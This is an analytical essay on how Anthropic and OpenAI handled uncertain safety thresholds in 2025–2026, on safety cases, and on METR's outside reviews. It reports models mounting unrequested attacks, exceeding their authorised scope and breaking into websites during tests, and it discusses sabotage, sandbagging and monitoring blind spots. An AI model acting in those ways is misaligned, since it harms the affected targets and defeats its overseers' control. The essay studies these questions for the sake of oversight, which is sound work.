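A safety policy is hard to evaluate until a model comes close to one of its thresholds. This has happened in public several times since 2025. In the three cases here, two at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, the company was at first unsure whether its model had reached the threshold and had to decide what to do in the meantime.

### Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 2025

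On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It did not claim that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. It could still rule it out for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day under ASL-2.

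Anthropic's policy required it to apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution unless it could make an affirmative case that Opus 4 was far enough from the threshold.

Some of the evidence came from a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Opus 4's system card (the developer's report on its tests of a new model), participants with access to the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Because a written plan is still far from a working weapon, the result could not establish that the risk was high, but Anthropic thought it too strong to dismiss.

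To prevent misuse, Anthropic ran classifiers that look for content connected with such weapons, paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and monitored use afterwards. To protect the weights from theft, it reported using more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access.

Most of this was already in the plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, including the layers of filters and monitoring, a bug bounty, and a rule that only approved software could run on staff computers. The plans did not include one of the most distinctive controls of May 2025, a limit that Anthropic had begun to impose on how much data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, such a limit slows a thief down and gives the security team time to notice. The timing was not a complete surprise, as Anthropic had warned in February, when it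 released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that its next model might well need ASL-3.

The package was therefore fairly predictable, even though the October plans were non-binding and the policy itself set only outcomes. But on 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed one of those outcomes. The ASL-3 security standard had required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy dropped that requirement for all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

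Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For weapons, ASL-3 addresses the danger of large numbers of people using a model without its filters. A universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any question, is more likely to cause this than theft of the weights, which few employees could steal anyway. The other ability that called for ASL-3 security was automating research. There, the company was worried that the AI system itself might sabotage work from the inside, which does not require theft.

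This is a sensible way to match controls to threats, but a single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unfiltered copy, so the small number of potential thieves is less reassuring than Anthropic suggested. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the new safeguards but objected that a company should not weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

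Both the defence and the criticism have merit. The change probably made little difference to the total risk, and Anthropic logged it publicly as a minor revision. It also kept some insider controls, such as two-person approval, that the narrower standard may not have required. But one purpose of setting a standard in advance is to stop a company from adjusting it when a launch is near, and Anthropic changed this one the week before the launch. After the change, outsiders could no longer use the standard to judge whether ASL-3 security could withstand a clever employee.

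### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for Critical cyber capability than for High. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber capability in February 2026, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

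On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face less than four weeks earlier. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August it announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also held back its largest planned run of that type until 28 August.

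OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, first to a limited set of organisations. It promised access "over the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and developers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), though OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

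OpenAI followed the main steps of its framework and tightened its controls on development more than three weeks before it settled the classification. As Anthropic did with ASL-3, it treated doubt as a reason for more protection.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI also met the framework's duty to halt development. It stopped some of the work and let the rest continue under stricter controls, which was enough only if those controls met the Critical standard, and OpenAI decides what that standard is. An outsider who knew the framework could have predicted that Astra would face restrictions before release. But because the framework gives only examples of safeguards, they could not have predicted which features the model would lack, or that ordinary subscribers would get a Critical model within days of its classification.

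Restricting features can still be a better response than withholding the whole model. Most people who want help with a spreadsheet or a program have no use for cyberattacks, so withholding it would deprive them of a lot for little extra safety. Supporters of case-by-case assessment want this kind of tailoring.

But the restriction mainly addresses what users ask for, and Astra's risks also include what it does without being asked. In late September the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, reported on a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In a simulation, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The result does not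 measure how the released model behaves with the classifiers on, but it suggests that refusing dangerous requests cannot be the only safeguard.

OpenAI's next decision concerned this second type of risk. The same month, it shelved the public release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The framework's High and Critical thresholds measure capabilities rather than this kind of behaviour, so a company that checked only whether a model had crossed the next threshold could have missed the problem. Here, judgement led to a stricter result than the thresholds alone would have required.

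### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but the company has changed the definition repeatedly. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up progress.

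By 10 February 2026 the lower threshold had become hard to use. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Models already scored too well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for the tests to distinguish between them. The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

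If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy required a written case identifying the most pressing risks from a model with harmful goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whatever it decided about the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 with the February remark. Anthropic could therefore do the work without first settling the unclear question of whether the model had crossed the threshold. This is easier when the work is writing a document than when it is, say, shutting down training.

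Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with a single one for models that can fully automate the work of top research teams or dramatically accelerate it. One test of dramatic acceleration was whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress. Anthropic wrote on its update page that the revision did not significantly change the substance, although it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition in the policy's changelog.

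The difference between the two readings is large. The policy gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would bring a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means fitting an 81-fold scaleup into one year. If AI doubled the progress in algorithms while computing power still grew threefold, the year's scaleup would be 3 × 9 = 27, equal to only a year and a half of normal progress. Researchers could therefore become far more productive without crossing the threshold.

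In July, Anthropic decided in version 3.4 that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if it was much faster than it would have been without AI. This could happen if growth in computing power slowed and AI tools made up the loss. Anthropic excluded this case because the trend might continue instead of accelerating, and the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. The company admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

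The reasoning fits that purpose, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of how much research depends on AI. If computing power later grew at its old rate again, progress could speed up sharply, and the company might have little time to react.

Under version 3.4 there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" the rate of progress to double, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

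### The November determination

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two (METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted figures). Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Michael Sellitto told a conference that Claude led about 3 per cent of the work of building a new model in March and 26 per cent in August. These percentages measure who does the work and are weak evidence of whether the pace of progress has doubled.

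Anthropic disclosed its decision in an unusual place, the prospectus it had filed to inform investors about its business and risks before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, it warned there that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

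On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model, with Mythos open only to vetted organisations, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the Mythos system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it thought the model was not close to replacing its researchers. On 10 November, the company announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The amended version no longer included the sentence saying that the company had not designated any current model.

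As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The company also has good reason to consider expected progress, since benchmark results show progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for them decides too late.

This approach gives outsiders less to check, because the filing does not identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. It is also hard to tell how appearing in a prospectus influenced the wording. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out a serious risk, which gives a company reason to disclose one early. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) notes that sceptics see such a filing as partly promotional, since a firm about to build self-improving AI may look like a better investment.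 Neither motive shows that the determination was wrong, and METR's separate work offers it some support. METR's researchers found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast this year on certain tasks, and that AI's role in research could explain about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

An outsider could therefore have guessed in October that a determination was near. What it would lead to was much harder to guess.

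### What followed under the policy

In its filing, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. The policy does list what the company will do at this threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of threats
- systematic checks for dangerous tendencies in its models
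- internal testers who find more jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounties
- Risk Reports on all this, with at least one outside reviewer

Anthropic had begun some of its safety work long before the determination. It had launched the security projects by April and met its goal for the internal testers in October. Some news coverage, such as Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, therefore overstated the determination's effect by presenting it as the moment that activated Anthropic's safety protocols.

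The rules on outside review also fit this case awkwardly. A full review becomes mandatory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. This duty depends on a particular model, but a trend can meet the threshold, and in November Anthropic based its conclusion on models that did not yet exist. The requirement to analyse a new internal model within 30 days has the same limitation, since it applies only to models the company is already using. The next regular Risk Report is due by February 2027.

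The commitments to delay probably did not apply either. One of them covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a determination based on expected models may satisfy its first condition. But it also requires a clear lead, and Amodei has written that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The other applies only if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, which seems unlikely given OpenAI's doubts about the rigour of its own arguments.

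The episode may still lead to a firmer rule. According to IT之家, Anthropic wrote in the 2 November version of the filing that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, and that it was considering a policy change to keep people in control. If it makes that change, the rule will come after the threshold that was supposed to trigger the response.

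### Was the delayed training run a consequence?

Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model on 30 November, twenty days after the determination. The delay affects pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. He explained that the company had raised the safety and security standards it required before training. Mathur reports that Anthropic had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was moving more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to safety work.

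The timing suggests a connection, and so do the measures, since the policy also lists stronger protection of the weights and better alignment for the research threshold. Playtech reports that Anthropic's founders had acknowledged in a letter to investors that safe development might require slowing the growth of capabilities, especially when AI systems themselves were speeding it up.

The evidence that the delay was a separate decision is stronger. The policy did not require it, and Amodei described it as a proactive step towards a higher standard, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. He had also been arguing for a slowdown since before the determination. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly, partly because it had advanced so fast since roughly the summer. Concern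 about that speed probably prompted both the determination and the delay, but no published rule connects the two.

*Amodei pide leyes para frenar a la IA de frontera* (Diario TI) reports that Anthropic presents its voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that it could extend the delay. It could also shorten the delay. The scope of the slowdown is uncertain too, since *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would go further than postponing a training run.

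The 14-day wait before a new model can help to improve its successors fits the purpose of the threshold more closely, because it slows the cycle directly. The wait does not apply to work on security, alignment and safety once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use. Rediff reports that Sellitto told the same conference that such a pause would need a method of verification. For now, outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of whether it observes the wait.

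### Unclear triggers and different responses

All three episodes began with an unclear trigger. Replacing fixed tiers with case-by-case assessment would not have solved this, because under both approaches someone has to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to require more safeguards. The episodes differed much more in how well the company had prepared its response.

| | ASL-3, May 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Automated research, February to November 2026 |
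|---|---|---|---|
| Finding on the threshold | Could not rule it out | Could not rule it out, then reached it | Hard to rule out, then met on expected models |
| Action during the doubt | The ASL-3 package | Stricter internal controls and a partial pause in training | A published report on sabotage risk |
| Safeguards known beforehand | Most of them, from a non-binding plan | Examples only | A list of projects, some already under way |
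| Duty to stop | Yes, if safeguards fell short | Yes, until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards | Only under stated conditions about competitors |

The unclear trigger for ASL-3 caused little trouble because Anthropic had the safeguards ready and its rule was to apply them when in doubt. It never had to decide exactly how dangerous Opus 4 was. For Astra, the doubt lasted 25 days and the default was also cautious, but OpenAI worked out much of its response during that time. For automated research, Anthropic spent much of 2026 refining the definition, and when it decided it had met the threshold, it still had to work out what that meant.

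A prepared response has a drawback, though. The more it costs, the stronger the temptation to trim it or to find that the threshold is still some way off. Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security just before it had to comply. The November determination, by contrast, obliged the company to stop nothing, which may have made it easier to announce. Under version 2.2, reaching the higher research threshold would have brought the old promise to hold back into play, because Anthropic had not fully defined the safeguards beyond ASL-3. Had those rules still applied, its leaders would have had a strong reason to conclude that the evidence was not yet good enough. (The July redefinition is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid the threshold, since Anthropic announced four months later that it had met it.)

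Three cases at two companies cannot isolate the effect of a policy's design, because the dangers also differed. Developers already knew how to filter questions about weapons when Anthropic planned ASL-3. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that automate their own development, so even a detailed list of safeguards written in advance might have included the wrong ones. But a company can commit in advance to wait, or to stop until an outside reviewer has looked at the evidence, without knowing which safeguards are right. Anthropic chose its 14-day wait only after it declared the threshold met.

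## Can outsiders check a case-by-case argument?

An auditor who works from a list of controls checks whether each one is present and working. Anthropic introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but for the next eleven months they did not run on its contractors' chats with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor could have found this gap by sending a forbidden question through every channel people used to reach the models. The test would have required a complete list of the channels, but no judgment about how dangerous the models were.

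Someone auditing an argument must judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose the company had argued that it could safely leave contractors unfiltered because it had vetted them. The auditor would have to consider how thorough the vetting was, what one dishonest contractor could have learned, and whether anyone would have noticed. Two competent auditors with the same files might disagree without either making an identifiable mistake.

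### How a safety case is built

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "a thief could not copy the weights without our noticing". Evidence is what people have measured or recorded, such as a test in which hired attackers tried to copy the weights. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it might be that the file is so large and the limit on outgoing data so tight that copying would take weeks, while the security team checks the traffic every day. The writers usually start with a broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until evidence directly supports each one.

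A reviewer can attack this structure in three places. The evidence may be poor, perhaps because the hired attackers were not very good. The evidence may be sound but the argument may still fail, for example if a thief could carry the file out on a disk. Or the narrower claims may all be true but leave something out, so the broad claim is still false. Omissions are the hardest flaw to find because everything on the page is correct.

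Anthropic's Risk Reports are looser than this but have the same purpose. The February *Risk Report* (2026) described the models' abilities and the safeguards for each of four threats, then rated the risk. For each threat, it considered both the risk Anthropic adds to that from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The ratings ranged from "very low" for automated research to low "with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons.

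### A chain of claims from the August 2026 report

The misalignment part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to a proper safety case. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a fully informed and reasonable person would consider a model's internal processing unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic trained it on. The company argues in eight numbered claims that misalignment is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The claims cover Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally.

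For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

It then assigns claims to the factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
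| Unknown and severe, in a wide range of situations | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations only | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight in secret. Claims 7 and 8 cover harm by routes Anthropic has not listed and misalignment created on purpose, both of which the table leaves out.

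One part of Claim 5, numbered 5.1, shows how a chain of reasoning works. It concerns harm that a model might do inside the company and that the company could still reverse. (It excludes diffuse sandbagging, in which a model quietly does poor work across many tasks.) Anthropic reasons in four steps:

1. A model that caused such harm would probably have to make many attempts.
2. Many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models.
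3. The monitoring would probably catch at least one of them.
4. Once it had caught one, Anthropic would probably be able to limit the harm.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so uncertainty accumulates. If each of the four steps is 90 per cent likely given the previous ones, the whole chain holds with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The third step also assumes that attempts are independent. If monitoring catches any single attempt one time in ten, it would catch at least one of twenty independent attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But if the model uses the same blind spot every time, the probability stays near 10 per cent however often it tries.

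Claim 1 is supposed to rule out that blind spot, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but doubts the monitoring. He notes that Anthropic's evaluations gave models unintended access to the internet, by his count 141,006 times, and that models broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after the trouble at OpenAI. This is good evidence against the third step, though the failures happened during tests, and Anthropic may monitor everyday internal use more closely.

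Together, the claims would have supported a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low", one grade worse than in February, because of its uncertainty. An outsider can follow this reasoning and find its weak points, which she could not do with only a rating. She cannot measure how often the monitoring catches anything without Anthropic's records.

### METR's review of the February report

METR has done most of the outside checking. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), it used unredacted drafts and other material. METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which examined the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR judged the evidence "generally clearly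 represented".

METR's next review, published in May, was less favourable. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Besides the public report, METR received a supplementary document with an internal review, some results of monitoring for faster AI progress, the questions from a staff survey, and details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers. It could also use material from the sabotage review, including redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions.

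Anthropic argued roughly as follows. The 16 employees it surveyed did not think Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The model therefore could not fully automate AI research, which Anthropic treats as an early sign for other fields, so the risk was very low.

METR found problems with most of these steps. The lowest probability the survey offered was "<50% chance", so an employee who chose it might have meant 1 or 49 per cent. Five of the 16 first chose a higher option. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after reconsidering. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure in these conversations, but it saw only summaries of them. Nobody followed up with the employees whose answers implied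 low risk. The survey also stated that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, citing its earlier experiments with software developers. In the best known, from 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster when they had taken 19 per cent longer. Those programmers overrated AI, whereas METR feared that the survey's respondents had underrated it. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust such surveys generally, but weaker evidence that this one made the model look too safe.

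The later steps had gaps too. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction. METR also thought AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted an explicit argument for this.

Nevertheless, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. A reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still find the argument for it weak, so reporting only whether she agrees leaves out her assessment of the argument.

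METR's labels partly hide this distinction. Its most serious label, "critical", applies only to issues that make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. The review contains no critical issues, so a reader who looked only for that label would conclude that the argument had passed. But METR says it would have labeled some issues critical if it had not had outside evidence and more information from Anthropic.

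METR began its review on 6 March, a month after Opus 4.6 came out, and part of the evidence that reassured it existed only because the public was already using the model. That kind of evidence won't be available when a developer first decides whether to deploy a new model.

METR expected Anthropic to make two small corrections. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and METR expected it to make clear that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR also expected it to add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. In anticipation, METR removed two of its objections, and it published both versions of the review, which reach the same verdict. It also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1 per cent, along with measurements such as gains in algorithmic efficiency over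 time.

### Later reviews

METR wrote two reviews of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. According to Mowshowitz, they questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

METR had about 11 weeks, internal data and staff interviews for the section on automated research. In its May review, limited access meant it could only criticise Anthropic's argument. This time it could also make its own estimate of the speed-up. It estimated a twofold speed-up, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been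 crossed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

| METR review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text | METR's view of the risk | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | Public report, survey questions, monitoring results, internal review | Could veto or redact; did neither | Very low | The evidence in the report does not establish this |
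| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal report only | Could veto or redact; did neither | Low | Doubts about the method |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Private report, extensive internal data, interviews | Could redact, and did so in the accompanying assessment | Low for the models of 15 July | An early-warning threshold may already have been crossed |

METR's objection in May about acceleration without full automation proved important. By November, METR attributed most of the faster progress to AI, although people still directed the research. METR had therefore found a gap in the argument several months before the company announced that it had met the threshold. That announcement came five days after METR's November reviews, but no published evidence shows that the reviews caused it.

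Outsiders can also check some things without an invitation. Readers of Anthropic's published material on Claude Mythos 5 noticed that the assessment of chemical and biological risk may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged how much the model could help with chemical weapons. Outsiders can easily criticise the number of experts, but it is harder for them to check whether those three were right.

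### After an unfavourable review

Anthropic's policy does not require it to withdraw a model or postpone the next one if a reviewer finds its argument inadequate, and neither of its two commitments to delay depends on a reviewer's verdict. Anthropic must get a full outside review only in certain cases. Otherwise, it promises to "work towards a practice of" seeking one, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight body, may request one, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report.

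An unfavourable review can still embarrass the company, inform its staff and give regulators something to quote, but only if people can read it. Until October 2026 Anthropic could veto METR's reviews. That month the company gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and agreed that METR could publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for its work, but developers give it access and free use of their models. They can withdraw that access, so METR's independence is better protected financially than in its access to information.

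Redactions limit what most outsiders can check. Anthropic removed text from the public sabotage report on Opus 4.6 if it could help people misuse the model, or if it was commercially sensitive and the public benefit did not justify disclosure. Anthropic's technical employees could read the redacted passages, and the company said some outside reviewers would too. One appendix in the February Risk Report is so heavily redacted that even its title is missing from the contents list.

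Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe. According to Rodriguez, the missing material includes most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much of the speed-up came from AI. Mowshowitz notes that the report also lacks the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

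These are plausible reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a rival do the same. But the public then cannot check the argument and has to trust the reviewer. If two reviewers with full access disagreed, a reader would have little basis for choosing between them.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

British oil companies have had to produce safety cases for more than thirty years. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Until then, the government had relied largely on detailed regulations and inspections. An inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster and found little wrong. Cullen considered such inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe.

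He recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator. The operator would have to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, and show that it had controlled them and that staff would have a refuge and a way to escape. He also wanted a new regulator and rules that set goals, with fewer that prescribed equipment. The government made HSE responsible for offshore safety, and regulations that took effect in 1993 made it illegal to operate an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

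No disaster on that scale has happened on a British platform since. This is consistent with safety cases working, but companies also spent heavily on new valves, refuges and training after 1988, and disasters of that size were rare even before. When HSE checked nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found wide differences in how well operators maintained safety-critical equipment. An accepted safety case had not ensured that the equipment it relied on was in good condition, and HSE could discover this because its inspectors visited the installations.

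The public usually cannot read offshore safety cases either, but secrecy does less damage there because the regulator, HSE, can see the whole case and refuse to accept it. METR now has nearly as much access to information at Anthropic as HSE has offshore, but no comparable power to stop the work. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before training continues would put the check at the right time, but OpenAI would still decide whether to accept its own case.

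### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because leaking fuel had reached a hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, and another company, QinetiQ, had served as independent adviser.

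Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review of the Nimrod accident, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented it. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ supported the result without reading BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave found that a general assumption underlay these failures. People believed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and this had turned the safety case into paperwork.

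Frontier developers face a similar temptation to rely on past experience. In the August report, Anthropic gives its experience with earlier models as one of several reasons for thinking severe misalignment unlikely. That experience is some evidence, but it is a weaker guide than an old aircraft's record, because an aircraft stays roughly the same while each new model can do things its predecessors could not.

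The Nimrod's safety adviser was formally independent, but that also did little to protect the aircraft because the adviser had not read the material. METR evidently did read the material for its May review, which identified a single missing answer in a survey of 16 people.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the method itself encourages such failures. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She thought engineers should instead look for ways the system could cause harm, preferably while they could still change the design. She also found little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, since most of the literature explains how to write them or reports opinions about them.

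She has praised SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, which began after the Thresher sank in 1963. It requires objective proof that each critical part meets its specification, and no submarine certified under it has been lost. The programme is closer to a demanding checklist than to an open-ended argument, but it deals with flooding, a narrow and well-understood danger.

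Supporters of safety cases accept much of this criticism. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped to develop a standard way of drawing safety arguments, published a catalogue of bad practice in 2008. It included cases written to excuse a finished design and cases that nobody consulted once they were complete, which he treated as misuse. The computer scientist John Rushby later replied that reviewers can counter confirmation bias by searching for "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might not hold. He added that a standard also rests on an argument about why following it makes a system safe. That argument is often unwritten, so nobody can attack it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who run the equipment write them. He suggested the name "Risk Cases" to discourage the idea that safety was already settled.

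It seems to me that Leveson is right about the bias that usually occurs, and that Rushby's remedy could counter it. Neither side has shown with accident data that safety cases do better or worse than good standards. Rushby's point about unwritten arguments matters a great deal for frontier AI, because a list of safeguards for a new kind of model would rest on untested assumptions, and a written argument at least makes them visible. Anthropic does supply some defeaters itself. Its August report lists four ways its conclusion on misalignment could be wrong, for instance that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An outside reviewer with full access should write the strongest opposing case, since the company has the least reason to do it well.

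### Meeting every item on a list

Checklists fail in a different way, because an honest inspector can pass something that meets an outdated rule but is still unsafe. The Titanic sailed in 1912 with more lifeboats than British rules required, but they had room for only 1,178 of the about 2,200 people on board. The rules set the number of lifeboats by the ship's tonnage, and regulators had not updated them for ships of its size.

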